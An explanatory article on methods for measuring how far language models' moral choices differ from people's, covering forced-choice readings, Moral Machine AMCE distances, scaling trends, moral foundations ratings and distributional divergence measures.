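# Measuring how far AI models' moral preferences deviate from human ones, and how certain the comparison is

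## What is being measured when a model's moral preferences are compared with people's?

A large language model is a program trained to predict text. People now consult these models on decisions in medicine, law, hiring and criminal justice, where moral considerations often conflict. Researchers study how a model settles such conflicts by giving it moral dilemmas, recording which options it picks, and comparing its choices with people's. A moral preference here is a tendency to choose one option over another in a moral dilemma. Researchers infer it from choices, and the term implies nothing about what goes on inside the model. The reference group is the set of people whose answers are used for the comparison. A deviation is any number that measures how far the model's moral preferences are from the reference group's.

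### Forced choice

Many of these experiments use forced choice, in which the respondent sees two options and has to name one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, describe two states of the world, ask the model which it would prefer, and tell it to reply with only "A" or "B". Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, show two one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and ask which is morally worse. People and models can answer the same question with the same wording, and researchers don't have to interpret free-text answers.

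The format also prevents models from choosing a compromise. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) describes a pilot test on conflicts between self-interest and the interests of others, in which models could choose a selfish, generous or balanced option. Every model chose the balanced option every time. The researchers then removed it, so that a model had to choose, for instance, whether a friend with $100 should keep all of it or donate all of it.

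Forced choice produces a pick even when the respondent has no preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she prefers the death of two acquaintances or the death of one friend. If an interviewer insists, she will name one, and her answer will look like a preference. A single trial cannot distinguish a random answer from a firm one, so researchers try to measure a choice probability, which is how often, or with what token probability, a respondent picks a given option.

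### Two ways of reading a model's choice

A model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains that the model draws each token at random from its vocabulary, with some tokens more likely than others. A setting called temperature changes these odds before the draw. Values below one make the most likely tokens even more likely, and values above one spread the probability more evenly. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token.

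Researchers can read the probabilities before any draw takes place. Wasson and colleagues label the options "1" and "2", look up the probabilities p₁ and p₂ that the model assigns to those two tokens as the start of its answer, and compute

P(option 1) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂).

If the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "1" and 0.38 to "2", its choice probability for the first option is 0.60 / 0.98, or about 0.61. A single query is enough to calculate this, and in this set-up the same prompt returns the same value every time. For a person, the choice probability has to be estimated from repeated trials.

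The alternative is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 28 models, sampled answers at a temperature of one, matched each to one of two actions, and used each action's share of the answers to estimate the probability that the model chooses it. Counting works even when a company hides the token probabilities. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of 78 moral dilemmas with answers on a seven-point scale, reads token probabilities for seven models and draws 20 answers per question from the eighth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which does not expose them. But counting adds chance error. On a two-option question with a true probability of one half, 20 draws leave a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the difference between 10 and 12 picks out of 20 could easily be chance.

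The two readings can also contradict each other. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared them on survey questions about public issues. The most likely option letter at the first token differed from the written answer in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama2-7b-Chat, a small open model from 2023, and in 13.3% for the largest model in the same family. Some replies began with a word such as "Sure", and others were refusals. In both cases, the first-token method compared the probabilities of option letters that the model was not about to write.

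More recent models largely avoid that trouble when the prompt demands a single number. In the five models that Wasson and colleagues queried between January and April 2026, the two labels together held between 98.4% and 99.99% of the first-token probability on average. But the first token still comes before any reasoning. All five models ran with reasoning switched off, and the researchers leave open whether deliberation would change the structure of the choices. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) takes readings at two points, straight after the dilemma and again after the model has written a deliberation of up to 64 sentences. The earlier reading describes the model's immediate answer, and an experimenter has to check whether it also describes the answer after reasoning.

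### Four comparisons from the same answers

Suppose a rescuer can reach only one of two groups. A person and a model each answer four versions of this dilemma many times. The invented results below show the share of answers that favour the first-named group, with the corresponding odds.

| Whom to rescue | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Two adults, or one adult | 80% (4 to 1) | 97% (32 to 1) |
| One child, or one adult | 67% (2 to 1) | 67% (2 to 1) |
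| Two children, or one adult | 89% (8 to 1) | 98% (64 to 1) |
| Two adults, or one child | 67% (2 to 1) | 94% (16 to 1) |

The most direct comparison is to subtract the choice probabilities for each dilemma. The gap ranges from zero in the second row to 27 percentage points in the fourth. This method keeps everything the respondents revealed about these four dilemmas, including how decisive they were. Comparing only each respondent's usual choice would have shown complete agreement. However, the gaps do not show why the preferences differ, and they cannot be used alone to predict the gap on a dilemma that nobody posed.

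Weights on moral features go some way towards both. The groups differ in number and in age, and a statistical model can estimate how much each feature moves the choice. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, described each patient by eight features, and fitted

ln [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = Σ β_F (A_F − B_F).

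The logarithm of the odds for patient A is thus a sum over the features F, where each term is a feature's weight β times the difference between the two patients on that feature. Counting doublings of the odds is easier for the rescue example. Odds of 4 to 1 are two doublings from even and odds of 32 to 1 are five, so a second life has a weight of 2 for the person and 5 for the model. Childhood has a weight of 1 for both. We can check these weights against the remaining rows. Two adults against one child should yield 2 − 1 = 1 doubling for the person and 5 − 1 = 4 for the model, which matches the table.

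All of the deviation therefore lies in how much numbers count. The weights extend to new cases if features simply add up, which may not be true for real respondents. Some studies instead express weights in percentage points, as the average change in an option's chance of being chosen when one feature changes and the others vary at random (the average marginal component effect, or AMCE).

An ordering records only how the outcomes rank. Both respondents rank them, from least to most preferred, as one adult, one child, two adults, two children, so the deviation by this measure is zero, and the difference between odds of 4 to 1 and 32 to 1 is lost. The top of the ranking is also partly inferred, because no row compares two children with two adults. Their places follow only if the weight on childhood in the second row also applies to that comparison.

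Utilities assign a number to each outcome so that the differences between the numbers express strength of preference. Counted in doublings, with one adult at 0, the person's utilities are 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the model's are 0, 1, 5 and 6. If both sets are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the step from one child to two adults covers a third of the person's scale and two thirds of the model's, a disagreement that the ordering does not show.

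### Order and distance

A respondent's preferences form an ordering only if they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two outcomes, the respondent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a respondent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), numbers can represent a preference over a finite set of options exactly when both conditions hold. If a preference is just a choice, forced choice guarantees completeness, since every question gets an answer. It doesn't guarantee transitivity, because a respondent can still judge A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, which gives no ranking.

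Numbers that show only the order of outcomes are ordinal. The person's utilities could just as well be 0, 1, 2 and 300, because any numbers that rise in the same order represent the ranking equally well. Averages of ordinal numbers are meaningless, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. An even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, above the first.

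Cardinal numbers also represent the distances between outcomes. The classic way to obtain them uses lotteries. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok is then three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The scale can run from 0 to 1, with Bangkok at 0.75, or from 1 to 5, with Bangkok at 4. The zero and unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but the ratios between distances are fixed. Mazeika and colleagues instead infer distances from choice probabilities with a random utility model, which allows the utility of each outcome to fluctuate. If a respondent chooses each of two outcomes about half the time, the model usually places them close together, but a respondent who answers carelessly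 will also produce such an even split.

The arbitrary zero and unit limit any comparison between respondents. Two people may agree on the holiday ranking and on the lottery while one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. Their utilities match, but without further assumptions we can't tell whose preference is stronger. Stretching two scales to the same length, as in the rescue example, sets their units by convention. If the model's weights had been 4 and 2, its stretched utilities would have matched the person's, but its choice probabilities would still have been more extreme.

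The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Takemoto that used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on the choices of self-driving cars. The larger models leaned the same way as people did in aggregate, but they chose that way almost every time, while human preferences varied in strength. The models therefore look much closer to people when the comparison uses only the direction of each preference than when it uses choice probabilities.

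Part of that contrast comes from comparing one respondent with a group. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on kidney allocation in which one dilemma split the answers 63% to 37%, although participants gave their own usual answer about 86% of the time on average. The split therefore came mostly from disagreement between people, whereas a 63% figure from a model describes a single respondent.

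### Four kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty enters such a comparison from four sources, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

A model may have no clear preference between two actions. When Scherrer and colleagues posed deliberately ambiguous questions, such as whether to tell a white lie, most models spread their probability over both actions. Entropy measures this spread, from zero when one option is certain to its maximum when all are equally likely.

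Measurement error comes from the instrument. Wasson and colleagues swapped the order in which two wrongs appeared on the page, a change with no moral relevance, and the resulting ranking, or the pattern of failures to form one, changed in 26 of 30 sets of questions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) applies two older ideas from psychology to this problem. Test–retest reliability is the stability of scores when the same respondent retakes a test, and parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between versions of a test that mean the same thing. This kind of error can look like indecision, because a model that always picks the first option averages 50% over the two orders, as does a model that is evenly split in each.

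Human preferences are uncertain too, because people disagree with one another and sometimes change their own answers. Keswani and colleagues gave participants the same kidney allocation dilemmas over several sessions. Participants changed their answers about 6% to 20% of the time, more often when each patient had some advantage over the other.

Normative uncertainty is doubt about which moral view is correct. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, distinguishes it from empirical uncertainty, which is doubt about facts. The trolley problem shows the difference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes, the case stipulates that turning the trolley will certainly kill one person and that leaving it will certainly kill five. Someone who accepts this and still does not know whether to turn it has a moral doubt, which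 sampling more people or more model answers will not remove.

Deviation is therefore a descriptive quantity, and a model may differ from people without being wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the statement that someone prefers X to Y, which is about that person, from the impersonal claim that X is better. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants rated the moral reasoning of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, slightly above that of a representative American sample and also above that of an expert ethicist. These ratings are human judgements too, so they cannot show that the model is correct. Agreement with people cannot show this either, since a model that reproduced the reference group's answers exactly would also reproduce its mistakes.

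## How far are models from people in trolley-style dilemmas?

Several research groups have measured deviation with dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016 that asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Much as in the trolley problem, the car either stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills another. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories and summarised them in nine numbers, one for each moral feature. Researchers compute nine matching numbers from a language model's answers to the same kind of dilemma and use the distance between the two lists as the deviation.

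### What the Moral Machine asked

Visitors answered 13 dilemmas per session. Twelve tested six features of the characters, with two dilemmas for each: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, physical fitness and social status. In an age dilemma, a boy and a woman might be weighed against a man and an elderly woman, so that the sides differed in age but matched in size and mix of genders. In a number dilemma, one side had the same characters as the other plus at least one more. The thirteenth dilemma was entirely random.

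Three other features varied at random in every dilemma: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas, so a visitor would almost never see the same one twice.

Randomisation separates the effect of one feature from the effects of the others. The website drew the crossing signals independently of age, so young and old groups jaywalked equally often on average, and a difference in how often visitors spared them reflects their ages. If the elderly characters had usually been jaywalking, an apparent preference for the young could have reflected a preference for people who obey the law.

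### Estimating the effect of one feature

Awad and colleagues estimate each AMCE by linear regression, with two rows of data per dilemma, one for each group. *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023) contains an example. A car carries a baby, a female athlete, a female doctor and a cat. On the crossing are the same four kinds of character and a male athlete. The respondent spares the passengers, so the row for the smaller group has Saved = 1 and More = 0, and the row for the larger group has Saved = 0 and More = 1. Over all the number dilemmas, the researchers fit

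Saved = α + β · More + error.

The coefficient β is the AMCE for number. Since More has only two values, β equals the share of larger groups that respondents spared minus the share of smaller groups they spared. The same regression works for the other features, with a different variable in place of More.

Exactly one group survives each dilemma, so the two shares add up to 1. If respondents spare the younger group in a share p of the age dilemmas, they spare the older group in 1 − p of them, and

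AMCE = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

The human AMCE for age is 0.49, which means visitors spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. An AMCE of 0 means an even split, 1 means respondents always spared the younger group, and −1 means they always spared the older one.

The real analysis needs some adjustments because the features are not completely independent. Passengers, for instance, cannot jaywalk. The researchers therefore compare passengers with pedestrians only in dilemmas without crossing signals, and they compare lawful with unlawful behaviour only where both groups are on foot. They reweight the data because dilemmas without signals came up more often than the others. They also adjust the standard errors because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

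The nine human AMCEs are below. In their text, Awad and colleagues state the values for age and for staying on course. The other seven are approximate readings from their bar chart, to the nearest 0.05.

| Feature | Side that people favour | Human AMCE | Share of choices for that side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets | 0.60 | 80% |
| Number | The larger group | 0.50 | 75% |
| Age | The younger group | 0.49 | 75% |
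| Law | Pedestrians crossing legally | 0.35 | 68% |
| Social status | Higher status | 0.35 | 68% |
| Fitness | The fitter group | 0.15 | 58% |
| Gender | Women | 0.10 | 55% |
| Place | Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Intervention | Staying on course | 0.06 | 53% |

These values depend on how the researchers paired the groups. The main analysis always compares young with old and humans with pets. Awad and colleagues estimate that adding dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, at equal weight, would halve five of the character effects and increase the effects of law, place and intervention. Researchers comparing a model with these values therefore have to pair the groups the same way.

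The sample is very large but self-selected, and Awad and colleagues describe it as close to the "internet-connected, tech-savvy population". Preferences also differ between countries, which the averages don't show. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray argue that people appear to want lives treated unequally only because they are forced to choose.

### From nine numbers to one distance

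The list of a respondent's nine AMCEs is its preference vector. If m is the model's vector and h the human one, the Euclidean distance between them is

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²].

This is the ordinary straight-line distance, extended from two or three dimensions to nine. The invented example below uses three features.

| | Humans over pets | Young over old | Women over men | Distance from people |
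|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | – |
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Model C | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

Model A differs from people by 0.2, −0.1 and 0.2. The squares of these differences add up to 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.09, and the square root gives a distance of 0.3. Model B is also 0.3 from people, because its preference for sparing humans over pets is weaker than theirs. Model C is the same distance away because it prefers to spare men, while people slightly prefer to spare women. Someone choosing between the three models would probably want to know how each one deviates, which the distance alone doesn't show.

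### What Takemoto's studies found

In an early application to language models, *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) turned the pictures into written descriptions and asked four models to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2". The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, and Meta's Llama 2 with seven billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Each model received 50,000 dilemmas, except GPT-4, which received 10,000 because of its cost.

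Like people, most of the models favoured sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. In GPT-4, both preferences were stronger than in people. The two OpenAI models were closest to the human vector, and PaLM 2 was furthest from it. PaLM 2 slightly favoured smaller groups and people of lower status. Unlike people, all the models except Llama 2 mildly favoured sparing the less fit.

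Takemoto then asked PaLM 2 to explain some of its unusual choices. When it had spared the smaller group, it often gave the reason that fewer people would die. It gave the same reason in fitness dilemmas where the groups were equal in size. Explanations a model writes after choosing are weak evidence of what produced the choice, but these misstate the facts of the dilemma, so at least some of PaLM 2's distance from people may come from misreading the question. The AMCEs cannot separate such misreading from a different moral preference.

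Refusals can also distort the comparison. Llama 2 gave a usable answer to about 80% of the dilemmas, and Takemoto left out a larger version with 13 billion parameters because it answered almost none. The analysis discards unusable answers, so if a model refuses some kinds of dilemma more often than others, its vector mostly reflects the kinds it answered more often.

The same group next tested 52 models, including several versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma, and found that larger models tended to be closer to people. That study had too few models to establish how the distance changes with size. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 75 configurations, where a configuration is a model with a particular setting, such as reasoning switched on or off. Their sizes run from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters.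 The distance D falls with size S approximately as

D ∝ S^(−0.10).

Increasing a model's size tenfold reduces the distance by about 21% (10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79). Halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large (2^10 = 1,024).

Model size accounts for half of the variance in the logarithm of the distance (R² = 0.50). Based on the residual spread that Takemoto reports, a typical configuration lies about 25% above or 20% below the fitted line, which is as large as the effect of a tenfold change in size. The exact shape of the curve is also uncertain. A logarithmic curve has an R² of 0.47, but this is not strictly comparable with 0.50 because it describes the distance itself rather than its logarithm.

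Models that write out extended reasoning before they answer were closer to people than other models of the same size. The estimated reduction in distance shrinks with model size, from about 30% at one billion parameters to about 9% at 100 billion and none near 550 billion. This comparison is between different configurations and is not a controlled experiment on one model, although the sample includes models that ran both with and without extended reasoning.

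Newer models were no closer to people once Takemoto accounted for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, a short period for detecting a trend. The sizes of the commercial models are estimates because their developers do not publish them. Larger models also usually receive more computation and better training, so the result for size does not show that adding parameters alone would bring models closer.

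### How far away is a coin?

A 21% reduction is hard to interpret without some idea of which distances are large. One reference point is a respondent who decides every dilemma by flipping a coin. It spares each kind of group half the time, so its AMCEs are all zero, and its distance from people equals the length of the human vector:

√(0.60² + 0.50² + 0.49² + 0.35² + 0.35² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.06²) ≈ 1.07.

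Rounding in the chart readings could shift this length by up to about 0.05. We can also find a minimum length without the chart readings. Species and number have larger effects than age, so each is at least 0.49, and intervention has the smallest effect, so each of the remaining five is at least 0.06. The length is therefore at least 0.86.

*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports distances for three older models, each tested on 10,000 dilemmas. The table compares them with the coin's distance and with typical distances for models of four sizes. The typical distances are calculated from one of the lines Takemoto fitted in 2026, log₁₀ D = 0.142 − 0.096 log₁₀ S, where D is the distance and S is the model's size in billions of parameters.

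| Respondent | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| Typical model with 1,000 billion parameters (Takemoto) | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, 2024 (Kim and colleagues) | 0.85 |
| Typical model with 100 billion parameters (Takemoto) | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5, 2023 (Kim and colleagues) | 1.02 |
| Coin flip | about 1.07 |
| Typical model with 10 billion parameters (Takemoto) | 1.11 |
| Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, 2023 (Kim and colleagues) | 1.23 |
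| Typical model with 1 billion parameters (Takemoto) | 1.39 |

GPT-4o was the closest to people of the three models that Kim and colleagues tested, but it was only about 20% closer than answering by coin flip. GPT-3.5 was too near the coin flip's distance for these readings to show which was closer, and Llama 2 was further away. On Takemoto's fitted line, a typical model becomes closer to people than a coin flip at around 15 billion parameters, or somewhere between 9 and 25 billion allowing for rounding.

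A model can be as far from human preferences as a coin flip without choosing at random. In Takemoto's first study, Llama 2 clearly tended to spare larger groups, people of higher status and passengers. Some of these preferences differ from people's in direction or strength, which is enough to put a model as far from people as a coin flip, or further. Kim and colleagues interpret an AMCE of zero as random choice between two groups, but a model that always picks the first option could also produce it.

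The distance is especially misleading for models that are more decisive than people. A model could always spare humans, larger groups, the young, people of higher status, the fit and women without contradicting itself, because these six character features come up in separate dilemmas. Its AMCEs would be 1 for those features and 0 for law, place and intervention. It would take the side that people usually favour on every character feature, but its distance from the human vector would be about 1.66, far more than the coin's.

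Some geometry shows why. If |m| and |h| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them, then

D² = |m|² + |h|² − 2 |m| |h| cos θ.

The cosine measures agreement about the relative importance of the features. It is 1 if the model's AMCEs are the human ones multiplied by a positive constant, and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. A vector's length measures how decisive the respondent is. The coin's distance from the human vector is |h|, so a model is closer than the coin only if |m| is less than 2|h| cos θ. Even a model with exactly the human pattern is farther away than the coin if its preferences are more than twice as strong as the human ones. The imaginary model above has a cosine of about 0.84, which indicates a similar pattern, but its vector is 2.3 times as long as the human one.

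This matters because real models tend to be decisive. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) adapted Moral Machine dilemmas to robots that must decide whom to help first, and found that models often favoured the larger group almost without exception. A large distance could therefore reflect how consistently a model applies a preference that most people share. Researchers could check this by reporting the cosine and the length of the model's vector alongside D, since both require only the AMCEs they have already computed.

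The formula also gives equal weight to a difference of 0.3 on species and one of 0.3 on gender, though nothing in the data requires this. Awad and colleagues used Euclidean distances too when they grouped countries by their preferences, but they first standardised each AMCE by its spread across countries, so a given difference counted for more on features where countries nearly agreed. A study of models could do the same, or weight features by how serious an error would be, and either might change its ranking of models. Because the formula squares differences, one difference of 0.6 adds as much to D² as four differences of 0.3.

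A single instruction can substantially change a model's distance from people. Kim and colleagues told models to answer as a particular kind of person, then compared their answers with those of the matching group of people. GPT-4o's distance was 0.71 when it answered as an older person and 1.16 when it answered as a progressive one. If Takemoto's trend holds, reducing the distance from 1.16 to 0.71 would require a model more than 100 times as large. Under the progressive persona, GPT-4o came to favour people of lower social status over people of higher status. In the human data, all the demographic groups that Kim and colleagues examined leaned in the same direction as each other on each of the nine features.

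### When more capable models are further from people

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) reports the opposite trend using a different method. Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed, divides moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Kirgis gave 21 models 116 one-sentence descriptions of someone breaking a moral or social norm, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers or an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The models rated each act from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong").

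The human baseline is the average rating of each act in a 2015 survey of American adults, which Kirgis describes as nationally representative. For each foundation, Kirgis subtracts the human average from the model's rating of each act and averages the differences. A positive result means the model rates violations of that foundation more harshly than people do. Unlike the Euclidean distance, this measure shows the direction of the deviation, but opposite deviations within a foundation can cancel out.

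Models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The largest gap was on loyalty. Kirgis compared whole sets of ratings using principal component analysis, which places each respondent on a map whose axes are the directions in which ratings vary most. For almost every company, larger and more capable models lay further from the human average on this map than smaller or earlier ones. The larger models gave even less weight to loyalty and authority, and even more to care, fairness and liberty.

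This is weaker evidence of a trend than Takemoto's regression, because Kirgis reads the movement from a two-dimensional map, which omits some of the variation in the ratings, and fits no curve relating distance to size. Kirgis calls the results preliminary, citing the small number of questions and model responses and the single sample of people. Still, the pattern recurs across companies in a consistent direction.

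The two instruments measure different things, which may be enough to explain the contrast. The Moral Machine has no feature for loyalty or sanctity, and its nearest equivalent to authority is whether a pedestrian obeys a crossing signal. A model's judgements could therefore move closer to people's on all nine features of the car dilemmas while moving further from people's on disloyal employees.

The instruments may also require different levels of ability. A car dilemma can describe up to ten characters, their positions, their legal status and two courses of action. If a small model loses track of who dies, its AMCEs shrink towards zero or become arbitrary, as PaLM 2's explanations suggest. A larger model that follows the description will come closer to people even if its moral preferences are no more human. Takemoto's plot fits this account, since distances vary widely among small models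 and cluster more tightly among large ones. Rating a single sentence from 0 to 4 is much easier. Once a model understands the sentence, further ability cannot reduce the deviation in this way, and differences from training become more visible.

The choice of models also matters. Takemoto's configurations vary in size by a factor of more than 1,000, and the smallest are too small for most commercial uses. Kirgis tested mainly large commercial models. Takemoto's trend predicts that a tenfold increase in size reduces the distance from human preferences by only about 21%, which is no more than the typical scatter around the trend line. A sample limited to large models could easily show no trend or a reversed one, even on the Moral Machine.

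The two studies also compare models with different groups of people. Takemoto uses a worldwide average of volunteers who visited a website about self-driving cars, most of them from Western countries by Takemoto's account. Kirgis uses a survey of American adults. Graham, Haidt and Nosek found in 2009 that American liberals put more weight on care and fairness than on loyalty, authority and sanctity, while conservatives weigh all five more evenly. A model whose ratings follow the liberal pattern will differ from the national average, but it might be close to a sample of young, liberal internet users. We can't tell how much of the contrast between the two studies comes from this difference in baselines, because no group of people took both tests. Giving both tests to the same models and the same people would show whether a model can approach people on one while moving away from them on the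 other.

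## How is deviation measured when people disagree among themselves?

The Moral Machine distance compares averages over thousands of dilemmas, so it doesn't measure whether a model's answers to a single dilemma divide the way people's do. A simple test for one dilemma is whether the model picks the answer most people chose. This works when nearly everyone agrees but is a poor measure when opinion is divided.

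Suppose people split 55 to 45 on a dilemma, and two models answer it many times. The first model always gives the majority answer, which people give only 55% of the time, so the gap is 45 percentage points. The second model gives the majority answer 48% of the time. It leans towards the minority answer, but the gap is only 7 points.

Comparing the model with individual people does not solve the problem. The first model's answer matches that of a randomly chosen person 55% of the time, and the second model's matches about 50% of the time (0.48 × 0.55 + 0.52 × 0.45). A model gets the highest possible score by always giving the majority answer, so the score favours models whose answers never vary.

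### Gap, divergence and cross-entropy

The distributional gap is the difference between the share of people, h, and the share of model answers, m, that choose an option in the same dilemma:

Gap = |h − m|.

With more than two options, researchers often use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions over all the options. It equals the share of the model's answers that would have to change for the distributions to match. With two options, it equals the gap.

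Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the midpoint between them. If P is the distribution of human answers, Q is the model's, and M is their average, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(y) log₂ [P(y) / M(y)] + ½ Σ Q(y) log₂ [Q(y) / M(y)],

where the sums run over the possible answers y. The result is 0 if the distributions match and 1 if they have no answer in common. Each sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, an older measure of how far one distribution departs from another. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), a study with 100 human labels per item, uses the square root of JS, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, because it is symmetric and cannot exceed 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence has neither property.

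Cross-entropy is high when people often choose answers to which the model gives a low probability:

CE(P, Q) = −Σ P(y) log₂ Q(y).

Its minimum is the entropy of the human answers, which a model reaches when its distribution of answers exactly matches the human one. The table shows all three measures for the dilemma on which people split 55 to 45.

| Model's split | Sides with the majority | Gap | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Cross-entropy |
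|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 48 to 52 | No | 0.07 | 0.004 | 1.01 |
| 99 to 1 | Yes | 0.44 | 0.24 | 3.00 |
| 100 to 0 | Yes | 0.45 | 0.27 | Infinite |

The gap is the easiest of the three measures to interpret, and it suits dilemmas with two options. It treats a seven-point difference the same wherever it occurs. Jensen–Shannon divergence gives more weight to differences near 0% or 100%. If people split 99 to 1 and a model splits 92 to 8, the divergence is 0.023, more than six times its value in the second row. Jensen–Shannon divergence is therefore a reasonable choice when there are several unordered options and the rarer answers matter.

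Any single number can still hide an omission. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of a group that splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, while a model splits 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.1, even though the model never gives an answer that 10% of people chose. Cross-entropy would be infinite. It suits cases where the model's probabilities are used to forecast people's answers, because ruling out a common answer is a serious forecasting error.

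Cross-entropy is less suitable for comparing dilemmas because it includes the entropy of the human answers. That entropy is 1 for an even split, so a model that reproduces the split exactly scores 1.00. If people are unanimous and the model gives their answer a probability of only 0.6, it scores 0.74, which looks better because lower scores are meant to indicate a closer match. Subtracting the human entropy removes this problem and leaves the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements* (Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2024) also found that cross-entropy can give paradoxical results, and that simple distances give more intuitive ones when there are two options.

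On an ordered scale, total variation distance ignores how far apart the ratings are. If everyone rates an act 7 out of 7 for wrongness, a model that always answers 6 and a model that always answers 1 both have a distance of 1 from the human ratings. The Wasserstein distance multiplies the share of answers that must move to match the human ratings by how far they must move, which gives 1 for the first model and 6 for the second. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, used it for the rating scales in a contest on predicting how people disagree about texts.

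Published divergences can be hard to compare even when the formula is familiar. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 600 explanations from 13 models into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. The two highest stages account for 86% of the model explanations, compared with about 20% of human reasoning. Kasat and colleagues report a mean Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.71, but the pooled shares in their table yield 0.36, or 0.60 after taking the square root. Averaging over separate models could explain the higher figure, since such an average can exceed the pooled one, but they give two conflicting ranges for the individual models, 0.20 to 0.76 and above 0.60. The models clearly use the highest stages more than people do, but the size of the difference remains unclear. Wu and Bodhwani recommend that researchers state whether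 they report the divergence or its square root, and which base of logarithm they use.

### Moral dilemmas from an advice forum

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) built the Moral Dilemma Dataset to measure how far models' moral judgements differ from people's on everyday problems. They started with posts from the second half of 2024 on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Other users reply with a verdict and usually a reason. The final dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma.

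Models may have seen the forum in training and could recall its verdicts. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post, then asked the same model three times whether the new version seemed to come from the forum. They kept the 7.2% of posts that it never flagged. This reduces the risk of recall, but the models then judged rewritten posts, whereas the human commenters had judged the originals. If the rewriting removed a detail that had influenced people, the measured gap between models and people would partly reflect that missing detail.

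Ten models then judged whether each person's behaviour was acceptable, as many times per dilemma as there were human judgements. The models, including GPT-4o-mini, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results describe an earlier generation. In their main results, Russo and colleagues report an average gap of 0.25 for the best single models, which were OpenAI's, but they list o1's individual score as 0.23. A panel that drew its answers from different models had a gap of 0.22. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender didn't help.

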